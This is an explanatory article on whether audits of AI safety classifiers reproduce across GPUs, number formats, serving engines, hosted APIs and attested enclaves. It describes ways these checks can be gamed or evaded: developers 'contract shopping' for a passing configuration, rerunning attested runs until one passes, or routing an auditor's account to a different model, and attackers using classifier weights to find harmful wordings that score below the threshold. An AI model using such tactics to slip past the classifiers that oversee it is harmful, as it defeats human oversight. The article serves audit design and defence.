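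Zhang and Chu found that every TF32 flip was within 0.082 of the threshold in log-odds, a common way of measuring distances between probabilities. For a threshold of 0.5, this corresponds to scores between 0.48 and 0.52. Under FP8, flips occurred up to 8.36 from the threshold, so even decisions that looked clear could change.

A setting's name doesn't always identify the arithmetic a GPU uses. Turning on TF32 flipped 41 decisions on one Nvidia GPU and 39 on another, but only four on an AMD GPU, because the AMD GPU used a different method under the same setting. An engine can also override a model's stated format, as vLLM does by default when it runs a model stored in FP32 as FP16.

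Using the same GPU may not help much if the engine is different. In BF16, 31% of the decisions that flipped on an Nvidia or AMD GPU flipped on both. For Transformers and vLLM on the same Nvidia GPU, the overlap was only 19%.

### Verdicts in the same audits

Zhang and Chu tested 84 verdicts for the four-billion-parameter model and another 144 for smaller models under changes that affected only the arithmetic. None of the verdicts changed in the planned tests. The only exception was the one described earlier, where survey weights had already put a gap almost exactly at its limit. The researchers conclude that ordinary changes in precision don't routinely reverse the result of a fairness audit.

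The BF16, FP8 and other reduced-precision setups did change some verdicts. The clearest case involved a second language model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. It predicted whether each of 20,000 people had a job, and the audit compared the results for men and women. The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women the model predicts are employed. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences between the two groups' rates of correct and mistaken predictions of employment. Each gap had to be at most 0.05 to pass.

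| Setup | People selected | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 0.0567 (fail) | 0.0515 (fail) |
| BF16, run with vLLM | 46.1% | 0.0516 (fail) | 0.0464 (pass) |
| FP8, run with vLLM | 54.4% | 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0394 (pass) |

The FP8 version passed both tests that the strict FP32 version failed, but this doesn't mean it was fairer. It selected many more people, which itself affects the gaps. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the thresholds so that every setup selected the same number of people, the demographic-parity gap under FP8 was 0.0541, which is too large to pass.

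The original verdicts were also statistically uncertain. Under strict FP32, the 95% interval was 0.043 to 0.070 for the demographic-parity gap and 0.033 to 0.070 for the equalized-odds gap. Both intervals contain 0.05, so a different sample of people might have changed either verdict even with the same arithmetic.

Every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the thresholds set in advance also had an interval that contained the limit. For the smaller language model and two simpler types of model, 17 verdicts had such an interval, and six of them changed. None of the other 43 did. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and they found an exception at a different threshold. FP8 passed a test that the reference had failed, although the reference's interval, 0.065 to 0.081, did not contain the limit.

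The choice of number format can change an audit's verdict even when sampling uncertainty already leaves that verdict in doubt. On the same 20,000 people, FP8 reduced the demographic-parity gap by 0.015 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.024), so the change in format almost certainly had a real effect on the gap. An auditor who reran the test would repeatedly get a pass in FP8 and a fail in strict FP32.

### Applying the results to safety classifiers

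All of these results are from fairness audits, so applying them to safety classifiers is an inference. The flip condition applies to any classifier with a score and a threshold, but the flip rates depend on the model and on how many prompts have borderline scores. A classifier trained on safety labels may give more extreme scores than a general model answering questions about census records, and would then have fewer flips. An audit set of deliberately difficult prompts could produce more flips.

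Verdicts may be more fragile in a safety audit than in a fairness audit. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups, so an error that raises everyone's score partly cancels out, which doesn't happen with a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. FP8 raised the share of people selected by almost ten percentage points, and a similar shift in the hypothetical safety audit would probably push false alarms well above the 5% limit. Such a large shift seems unlikely for a trained classifier, since Meta reports that its 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 changed the catch rate by 0.4 points and false alarms by 1.2.

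Direct measurements on trained safety classifiers are hard to find. The closest studies test the models that a safety classifier would check, not the classifier itself. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of batching on a chatbot's refusals, though it could only detect changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The rare individual changes were more often towards unsafe answers, and the apparent flips disappeared with batch-invariant routines. Pape and colleagues found that one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine.

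*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a security tool that combines fixed rules with language-model classifiers to find dangerous add-ons for AI agents. When the tool was checked against 200 labels assigned by people, 86.7% of its warnings were right, and it found 82.5% of the real problems. These figures measure the tool's accuracy, not how often its labels change between runs.

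Weng and colleagues' test of safety judges, described earlier, provides better evidence of variation between runs. When they repeated identical prompts, between 0.7% and 6.8% of decisions differed, depending on the judge. Outsiders can't see which GPUs or batch sizes the providers used, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to rounding. If the hypothetical classifier varied at even the lowest rate, about 14 of its 2,000 harmful prompts would get a different decision in a second run, and because it passed with no margin, it could fail by chance.

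## Deciding whether an audit result has been reproduced

An auditor who reruns the 10,000 prompts will often get scores slightly different from the developer's, even with identical files. The two parties should agree before the rerun on how much difference is acceptable, because afterwards each will know which rule favours it.

### Four acceptance rules

The limits in the table are only examples.

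| Rule | The auditor accepts the rerun if | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | Every score matches to the last digit | Any change that affects a score | No change in the scores, but it also rejects harmless rounding |
| Score tolerance | No score moves by more than 0.01 | Large changes, such as a wrong template | Flips near the threshold |
| Flip limit | At most 0.5% of decisions change | Widespread changes in what the classifier flags | A few flips that change the verdict |
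| Unchanged verdict | The classifier passes again | A result on the other side of the requirement | Any number of flips that cancel out |

Requiring identical scores is practical if the auditor has the same type of GPU and an engine that returns the same numbers every time. Zhang and Chu's example audit record lists a checksum of all 20,000 scores from each run, so two parties can easily compare runs without exchanging the scores. But the rule can be too strict. Their four-billion-parameter model made the same decisions in two runs with vLLM in BF16, although the scores were not all identical.

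A score tolerance allows for rounding, but two runs that agree within it can still reach different decisions on prompts that score near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, this can happen to prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.51. A tighter tolerance narrows this band but doesn't remove it, so an auditor who uses a tolerance should count the prompts in the band and compare their decisions separately.

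*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compares image models' outputs on a CPU with their outputs on a GPU or from compiled code, using several tolerances. At each of the three tightest tolerances, 120 of 168 comparisons passed. At the loosest, a thousand times the tightest, 124 passed. Li concludes that small numerical differences caused most of the failures, but this seems unlikely, since 44 of the 48 failures remained at the loosest tolerance.

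In one of Li's examples, an object detector's raw outputs agreed to within 0.00001, but the objects it reported were different. The small differences had changed the order of the candidate objects, and a later step depended on that order. Sorting the candidates by a fixed rule solved the problem. Li therefore checks the final result as well as the raw outputs, and an auditor should likewise check a safety classifier's decisions as well as its raw outputs.

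A flip limit applies directly to decisions, but one limit for the whole audit set can be too loose. In the hypothetical audit, a limit of 0.5% allows 50 flips. If all 50 were on harmful prompts that the classifier had caught before, the catch rate would fall by 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and Chu recommend tolerances that depend on how many records each statistic uses. One flip on a harmful prompt changes the catch rate by 0.05 points, while one flip on a benign prompt changes the false-alarm rate by only 0.0125 points, so harmful and benign prompts need separate limits.

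The verdict matters most to whoever set the requirement, but a matching verdict is weak evidence that the auditor has the right classifier. If the developer reported 1,840 caught prompts and the auditor's copy caught 1,990, both would pass, even though the copies almost certainly differ in more than rounding. It makes sense to compare the scores, decisions and verdict, and to report all three results.

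### A second run on another GPU

Suppose that the auditor runs the hypothetical classifier on a different type of GPU, with every file and setting in the manifest unchanged.

| | Flagged in the first run | No longer flagged | Newly flagged | Flagged in the second run | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful prompts | 1,840 | 6 | 2 | 1,836 | 91.8% |
| 8,000 benign prompts | 240 | 3 | 5 | 242 | 3.03% |

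The classifier now fails because it catches less than the required 92.0% of harmful prompts. Only 16 of the 10,000 decisions (0.16%) changed. If the largest score change was 0.008, the rerun meets both the score tolerance and the flip limit in the earlier table. However, its scores aren't identical to the original ones, and its verdict is different. A developer could therefore choose a rule under which the result was reproduced, and a critic could choose one under which it wasn't.

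The fall of 0.2 percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the 2,000 harmful prompts are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{2000}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points either way. The first run therefore gives a sampling interval of about 90.8% to 93.2%, and the second gives about 90.6% to 93.0%. Both contain the requirement, so neither run establishes whether the classifier would catch at least 92.0% of all such prompts.

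The fall in the catch rate still matters, despite the sampling interval, because it was measured on the same prompts. The interval describes how the rate might vary with other prompts. If the second GPU produces the same decisions each time, the classifier will fail this audit every time it runs on that GPU.

The flips are also poor evidence that the second GPU makes the classifier more lenient in general. If each of the eight flips among harmful prompts were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time.

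### The audit stability protocol

Zhang and Chu propose a procedure for reporting this kind of variation, which they call an audit stability protocol. They designed it for fairness audits, but nothing in its steps depends on fairness. It has six steps:

1. Before scoring anything, the auditor declares which execution contracts are admissible. These include the one used in deployment, strict FP32 as a control, and a reference in FP64. If FP64 would need several GPUs, the reference can be strict FP32, checked against FP64 on a sample. The auditor also declares the tests, the claim that the audit will make, and how to treat a score exactly at the threshold.
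2. For each run, the auditor reads the precision settings back from the software, multiplies two test matrices and compares the product with an FP64 result, and records which GPU routines ran.
3. The auditor scores the audit set twice under each contract, in separate processes. If the scores don't repeat, the auditor uses a larger number of runs, declared in advance.
4. The auditor counts the flips, notes how close they were to the threshold, and reports the range of each statistic over all the runs.
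5. The auditor classifies each verdict as numerically robust (the same in every run) or contract-dependent. For a statistic with a sampling interval, the auditor also says whether that interval leaves the verdict unsettled.
6. If a verdict is contract-dependent, the auditor either audits the contract used in deployment or narrows the settings, and says which.

The rule for ties in step 1 can affect many decisions, because BF16 has few distinct values and scores often exactly equal the threshold. On Zhang and Chu's income task, BF16 flipped 176 decisions with ties counted as positive, and would have flipped 241 with ties counted as negative.

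The test multiplication in step 2 can show when a setting hasn't taken effect. In the example audit record, its relative error was about 0.0000004 under strict FP32 and 0.0003 under TF32, so an auditor can easily tell the two modes apart. vLLM reported neither its settings nor a test product, and Zhang and Chu treat a contract as unverified if nobody can check it, as with a hosted service.

In step 4, the range of a statistic is called its stability interval. If M is the statistic, and its value in run r under contract c is M with those subscripts, the interval is

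$$I(M) = \left[\min_{c,r} M_{c,r},\ \max_{c,r} M_{c,r}\right]$$

For the two GPUs in the hypothetical audit, the results are:

| Statistic | Requirement | Stability interval | Numerical status | Sampling interval, first run | Sampling status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | At least 92.0% | 91.8% to 92.0% | Contract-dependent | 90.8% to 93.2% | Unsettled |
| Benign prompts flagged | At most 5% | 3.00% to 3.03% | Robust | 2.6% to 3.4% | Settled |

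The full protocol also includes strict FP32 and the FP64 reference, and adding them might widen the stability intervals. A stability interval covers only the contracts on the auditor's list, so results from a third type of GPU could fall outside it.

Scoring twice isn't always enough to reveal variation between runs, either. Zhang and Chu's 24-billion-parameter model gave identical scores in two BF16 runs with vLLM, but four decisions changed in a third run. Those changes didn't affect any verdict, but losing four catches would be enough to fail the hypothetical classifier.

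### Who chooses the contracts

If the developer chose the contracts, it could try several and submit only the one that passes. Zhang and Chu call this contract shopping. In their employment audit, for example, a developer could have submitted only the FP8 result, which passed both fairness tests. That result would have looked reliable because three FP8 runs gave identical scores.

The protocol therefore leaves the choice of contract to the auditor or to a published standard. The auditor must choose before seeing any scores, which also prevents them from searching for a contract that fails. The developer still has to disclose which configurations it runs, because the auditor can't declare a contract they don't know about.

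The right list depends on what the audit is meant to establish. To reproduce the result of one deployment, the auditor needs only that deployment's contract and the two controls. To support a claim that the result holds wherever the developer runs the classifier, the list must include every configuration the developer may use. In the hypothetical audit, a claim about the first GPU could still hold after the second run, but a claim about both GPUs could not.

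Zhang and Chu's own records are incomplete by their definition. None gives the version of the GPU matrix multiplication library, and those for vLLM also omit the batching and scheduler settings. This is a weakness, since nobody has yet shown that the full record is practical to collect. It also suggests that developers should have software write the record automatically, because even researchers studying this problem left things out.

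### Reporting the second run

An honest report of the hypothetical audit might read as follows:

With identical files, the classifier passed on GPU A, where it caught 1,840 of 2,000 harmful prompts (92.0%), but failed on GPU B, where it caught 1,836 (91.8%). Sixteen of 10,000 decisions differed between the two GPUs. The false-alarm rate was about 3.0% on both and met the requirement. The audit set is too small to show whether the true catch rate is above or below 92.0%.

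It would be wrong to report simply that the auditor reproduced the result, or to accuse the developer of inflating it. It would also be wrong to dismiss the failure as numerical noise, since users of a service running on GPU B would get the decisions that failed. Zhang and Chu warn against using rounding as an excuse to ignore a real problem.

If the service runs only on GPU A, the pass can remain valid for that configuration. If it runs on both GPUs, the developer could stop using GPU B or improve the classifier.

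The client could have avoided most of the argument by requiring the whole sampling interval to be above 92.0%. The classifier would then have needed to catch about 1,863 harmful prompts, and one that passed with a few prompts to spare could lose four catches and still pass.

### The price of determinism

The developer can reduce the variation by using batch-invariant routines, which give a prompt the same result whatever else the GPU is processing. The two main open-source serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, now include these routines.

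vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes batch invariance as a beta feature that operators enable with one environment variable. It works on Nvidia GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (roughly those since 2020) and on some AMD and Intel processors. An earlier release required an H100 or newer, so an auditor with an older GPU may need a newer version of vLLM than the developer used. The list of tested models includes Llama 3.1, Qwen3-8B and Granite 3.1 8B but no safety classifiers. Classifiers based on those models will probably work, but the developer should test this.

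SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says that its version also works with prefix caching and random sampling. Support for random sampling is useful for classifiers that write their labels at a temperature above zero, because a fixed seed can make the random choices repeatable.

Measured slowdowns vary a lot.

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version.
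- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for Nvidia's standard routine. When one request in a batch needed determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the time per generated token for two large models on four H100s. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers where requests were piling up.

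Xin and colleagues also developed a faster method, which fixes the choice of GPU routines in advance instead of letting the engine choose them according to the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving. With standard SGLang, changing only the load changed one model's final answer on 33 of 1,319 maths problems. SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every load, with about the same accuracy.

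Another approach keeps the standard routines and gives them inputs of a fixed shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size and the space for each prompt constant, which made it 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Sending one prompt at a time removes variation caused by other prompts, but some variation may remain. Qi and colleagues got different text from repeated runs on an H100 with a batch size of one, and the differences disappeared when they turned off Nvidia's default attention routine.

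All these speeds come from general language models, mostly generating long answers. A classifier that generates only one token spends most of its time processing the prompt, so its slowdown could be very different. The developer should measure it before deciding that determinism is too slow.

None of these methods would have prevented the failure on the second GPU, because Xin et al. and Qi et al. promise identical results only within one fixed deployment. Some FP8 models pose another problem, because the scale used to round a prompt's numbers can depend on the other prompts in the batch.

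Strict FP32 reduces the differences between GPUs as well, but it is slow. Zhang and Chu measured its cost for their four-billion-parameter model.

| GPU | Compared with | GPU time of strict FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | TF32 | 4.33 times |
| H100 | BF16, run with Transformers | 7.55 times |
| RTX 4090 | TF32 | 1.59 times |

The attention routine also changed in the BF16 comparison. For the 24-billion-parameter model, strict FP32 took 22.5 times as much GPU time as BF16.

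These costs matter much more for serving than for auditing. At the rental price Zhang and Chu used, a million decisions by the smaller model cost $42.49 in strict FP32 and $5.63 in BF16. A service that checks ten million prompts a day would pay about $425 a day instead of $56. An audit of 10,000 prompts would cost about 42 cents in strict FP32, so even a model several times as expensive could be tested repeatedly for a few dollars. Cost is therefore a poor reason to omit the strict control from an audit, although it is a reasonable one for serving customers in BF16. If the service does use BF16, the auditor has to test that too, because it is what users get.

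### Changes that reopen an audit

Under Zhang and Chu's protocol, any change to the execution contract reopens the audit. The old result remains valid only if rescoring the audit set gives the same decisions and verdicts. For a safety classifier, the contract also has to list the parts that determine what counts as harmful.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Weights, template, policy text, threshold or wrapper code | Run the audit set again and add prompts that test the change |
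| Precision, engine, libraries, batching or compilation settings | Run the audit set again and compare decisions and verdict |
| GPU type or driver | The same |
| Security patch | Install it as soon as necessary, then do the same |
| A hosted model that may change without notice | Run the audit set on a schedule and report the contract as unverified |

The first row needs extra prompts because the old audit set may not cover the change. If an engineer exempts fictional requests from the policy, for example, the auditor needs enough fictional requests to find out what the classifier now lets through.

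Security patches need a rerun, as other updates do, because a patched driver or a new version of PyTorch can include different GPU routines. As with lockfile updates, an urgent fix shouldn't wait for the rerun.

Zhang and Chu's condition is strict, because a single flipped decision after a driver update would invalidate the old audit. A workable alternative is for the original audit to declare separate limits on flipped decisions for harmful and benign prompts. Its result would stand if the rerun stayed within both limits and reached the same verdict. This would help most classifiers, but not the hypothetical one, which has no margin.

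For very large audit sets, Zhang and Chu suggest scoring a sample under the old and new contracts, finding the largest change in score, and then rescoring only the prompts whose scores are within that distance of the threshold. They haven't validated this shortcut, and the sample could easily miss the largest change. For 10,000 prompts, a full rerun takes so little compute that the shortcut isn't worth the risk.

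Existing rules provide little help with these triggers. Zhang and Chu note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, US guidance on banks' models and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on changes to medical devices all omit numerical precision, although the medical device guidance counts new hardware as a change. For now, the auditor and developer have to write the triggers into their contract.

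## What an auditor can check when the developer keeps the files

Most of the checks described so far require the classifier's files, and many developers won't hand them over. The auditor may then have to work at the developer's office, send prompts to a hosted service, or rely on special hardware that reports which software is running.

### Why developers keep classifiers private

Developers have a commercial reason to keep a classifier private. Collecting and labelling examples is expensive, and anyone with a copy of the weights could use the classifier without paying or train a competing one from it.

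Developers also have a security reason to keep the files. Someone with a copy can privately try thousands of wordings of a harmful request until one scores below the threshold, then send only that wording to the real service. An attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text would lower the score most. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers can at least notice and block an account that sends hundreds of variations of one request.

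These arguments are stronger against publishing the files than against showing them to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. They are also weaker for a classifier based on an open-weight model such as Llama Guard 3, because attackers already have everything except the private policy and threshold.

The auditor also needs to keep the 10,000 prompts in its audit set private. If the developer sees them, it can train the classifier on them, and passing the next audit would then be very little evidence that the classifier works on other prompts.

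The main argument for access is that testing from outside can reveal an error without revealing its cause. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes this problem with Perspective API, a hosted service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw's own early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and later researchers found that it flagged African-American English too often. But Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers had, so outsiders who measure these biases can't explain them.

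Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation didn't mention. This would be a serious flaw in a safety classifier, because a user could put a harmful request after 501 harmless characters. An auditor who has the wrapper code could find such a limit by reading it, while one who can only send prompts would have to think to test long ones. Access to the code isn't always necessary, though, since outside researchers reported Perspective's limit.

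### Four forms of access

The table compares four arrangements on the three questions that an auditor asks.

| Arrangement | Is this the software that the developer tested? | Does testing it again give the same result? | Is it the software now in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over the files | Yes, if checksums from the test exist | The auditor can find out | No evidence |
| Supervised run at the developer's site | Yes, if the auditor can compute the checksums | The auditor can find out during the visit | Only if the auditor can also inspect the live servers |
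| Hosted interface | No evidence | The auditor can compare results but can't explain a difference | Probably, but the auditor can't identify the version |
| Hardware-attested run | Yes, if the attestation covers every relevant file | Only if someone repeats the run | Yes, if the live service also provides attestations |

An on-site run is more useful when the auditor has more control over the machine. If the developer's engineer types the commands and reads out the results, the auditor is only watching a demonstration. A much better arrangement is for the auditor to bring the audit set and a checksum program, run both, and take the checksums away.

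A SHA-256 checksum reveals almost nothing about a large private file, so the developer has little reason to object to sharing one. But the checksum of an unmodified open-weight file would reveal which model the developer uses. And if a file contains only a threshold, anyone could find it by computing the checksums of 0.50, 0.51 and so on until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file.

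A hosted interface is the easiest arrangement for the developer, and it lets the auditor test something close to what users get. However, the developer knows which account belongs to the auditor and could send that account's requests to a different version of the classifier. The auditor can make this harder by sending some prompts from ordinary accounts, if the contract allows it. The developer also receives every prompt, so the audit set is no longer secret afterwards.

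Outside reviewers can also depend on the developer for basic resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Sending 10,000 prompts to a small classifier costs far less, but the developer can still withdraw access.

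### What happened to results from Perspective API

Perspective is an unusually well-documented example of a hosted classifier that changed. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Publishers, including the New York Times, used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to measure the toxicity of language model output. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and users choose the threshold, so it works much like a safety classifier.

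Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was sensible because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't stay on an old version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. Both rounds of scoring used a threshold of 0.5.

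| | Original scores | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Prompts labelled non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the fall calculated from its counts is 46%. Roughly one decision in ten changed, several times the share that changed when Zhang and Chu's main language model was switched to FP8. The texts and models are too different for a precise comparison, but an unannounced retraining can clearly change many more decisions than rounding does.

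The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score text from 37 language models as each was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, only about six months after HELM launched, 13 models got a different toxicity rate, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place.

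Mixing old and new scores causes a less obvious error. Researchers often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring a model's output while keeping the old prompt labels made the model look less toxic than rescoring both. An auditor who reruns only part of an old test on a hosted service could make the same mistake.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw can rerun an old test unless the company releases the models. Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do so, and have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to look up how Perspective scored those texts near the end of its life, but not to score new texts or recover earlier scores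 that nobody kept.

Other hosted services carry a similar risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its free moderation model under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and that the model behind this name may change.

An auditor who has only a hosted interface can still detect many changes by regularly sending the same control prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks like HELM. If an update flips a share p of all decisions, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen control prompts flips is

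$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 500 control prompts, the auditor has a 92% chance of noticing an update that flips 0.5% of decisions, but only a 39% chance if it flips 0.1%. Scores are more sensitive than decisions, so the auditor should compare those if the service returns them. Rounding could also cause a few flips, so the auditor should send the control prompts several times on the first day to measure how much the results normally vary. The control prompts should not come from the audit set, since the developer will see them each time they are sent.

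### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives an auditor evidence about software on a machine that someone else controls. It requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine, and even its administrator, shouldn't be able to read or change. It typically works as follows:

1. The developer builds an image of the program and publishes its expected measurement, a checksum that the hardware should report.
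2. The machine starts the image in the TEE. The hardware computes checksums of the firmware and the image and stores them in special registers.
3. The program creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret.
4. The auditor sends a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old reply.
5. A security chip signs the register values, the random number and the program's public key. It uses a separate secret key that never leaves the chip.
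6. The auditor checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the register values with the expected measurement.
7. The auditor encrypts data with the program's public key, so that only the program in the TEE can read it.

In a common design, a register can hold a chain of measurements. When another component loads, the hardware combines its checksum m with the register's current value R:

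$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean the values are joined end to end. Software that loads later can add to the chain but can't restore an earlier value, so it can't hide what loaded before it.

A successful check is good evidence that the machine started a particular image, but it does not show what the image does. The hardware will measure and sign an image that contains a hidden rule just as it would any other image. The auditor therefore has to connect the measurement to software that somebody has examined, either by inspecting the image or by rebuilding it from source code they have reviewed.

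A rebuilt image has to match the original bit for bit. A different timestamp is often harmless elsewhere in an audit, but here it changes the measurement, and the auditor can't tell from the measurement alone whether the program is different too. Solarin's test showed that few ordinary Dockerfiles produce identical images. If the source code is private, the auditor could review and build it on site and then publish the measurement. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but not the developer's claim about what its servers run.

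Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple publishes the servers' software images, which outside researchers can download and examine, and records the images' measurements in a public log. A device sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers can't rebuild the complete images from source. The published images are still much more useful than measurements alone, because a backdoor would have to be in a file that anyone can inspect.

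The measurement of the starting image doesn't cover files loaded later, which often include the model's weights. To cover the weights, the measured program has to compute their checksum and include it in the data that the chip signs. The same applies to the policy text and the threshold. If the program accepts a threshold from the operator without reporting it, the attestation will be valid whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.6.

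### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs for audits in which the developer keeps the model secret and the auditor keeps the audit set secret. Their design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit machine, the developer encrypts it and sends it to a TEE, which makes a quantized copy. The TEE publishes a signed statement with the checksums of both versions.
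2. **Audit.** A new TEE publishes an attestation with its public key. The developer and the auditor check it, encrypt their files and upload them. The TEE runs the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps that code and the model from interfering with the rest of the program. It then publishes one overall result with signed checksums of the model and the audit.
3. **Use.** The live service also runs in a TEE, which stops if the checksum of the model it receives doesn't match the audited one. Each user gets a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response.

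The TEEs publish the results and checksums in a transparency log, so outsiders can check which model the auditor tested and whether users are getting the same one.

Auditors of safety classifiers should be careful when the preparation stage includes quantizing the model, because the quantized copy can make different decisions from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat an audit of the quantized copy as a valid approximation, but the attestation shows only that the copy came from the original.

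Releasing only one overall result protects both sides' secrets, but it prevents the auditor from seeing which decisions changed between two runs. The audit code could instead return separate counts for harmful and benign prompts and a checksum of the full list of decisions.

In the audit stage of the paper's pseudocode, the chip signs the checksums of the model and the audit but not the result, although the text describes an attestation that covers all three. This is probably an oversight, but a real system has to sign the result too. Otherwise, someone could attach a different catch rate to a genuine attestation.

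### Speed and cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of TEEs. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, in a 4-bit format on CPUs. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic conversations. A small separate classifier labelled the model's replies to the toxic conversations. They also ran the benchmarks without an enclave and on a GPU.

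| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than four cores without an enclave. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Based on the costs in the table, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times for the prototype, but that figure matches the four cores without an enclave.

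Suppose each of the 10,000 prompts in the hypothetical audit takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and policy. If every token took as long and cost as much as in the prototype, the audit would take 31 days and cost $290 in the enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU. This is probably a large overestimate, because models usually read text much faster than they write it, and a classifier may write only one token. Even $290 would be a small part of the cost of an audit. But at the same rate, checking ten million prompts a day for a live service would cost $290,000 a day.

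Some newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, also support attestation. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on such GPUs could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one. They mention that the technology couldn't yet combine several GPUs. This shouldn't matter for a classifier with eight billion parameters, since its 16 gigabytes of weights fit easily on one H100.

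### Attested results that don't repeat

The first three rows of the table report runs of the same 4-bit model on the same benchmarks with a fixed random seed, but the share of toxic replies ranged from 1.7% to 2.4%, a difference of only three or four replies out of 500. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to random sampling, as the model chose its words at a temperature of 0.3. A fixed seed should normally make random choices repeat, so something else probably differed too, such as rounding or the order of the calculations.

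An attestation of the enclave run would be good evidence that the run produced 2.4%, but not that another run would produce the same number. A developer could exploit this by repeating the run until the classifier passes, then citing that run with a genuine attestation. A classifier with a 50% chance of passing each time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

The design in Attestable Audits offers some protection against unreported runs. The TEE publishes its first attestation before it receives the model, so anyone reading the published attestations could look for runs that started but have no result. A missing result might only mean that the machine crashed, so the auditor and developer should agree beforehand on the number of runs and an acceptance rule.

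### What attestation still takes on trust

Remote attestation lets an auditor rely less on the developer, but the auditor must then trust the hardware vendor. If the vendor is dishonest, or an attacker steals a signing key, a false attestation can look genuine. If Amazon used its own TEEs to attest to its own classifier, the auditor would still be relying mostly on Amazon's word.

Researchers have also found attacks on several TEEs, including an attack called BadRAM that interferes with how the processor addresses memory. The signed measurements cover the firmware, so an auditor can reject machines whose firmware has a known flaw. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the parties could run an audit on TEEs from several vendors and later choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more reliable but puts the secrets at greater risk, because an attacker who breaks any one of the TEEs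 could copy the model and the audit set.

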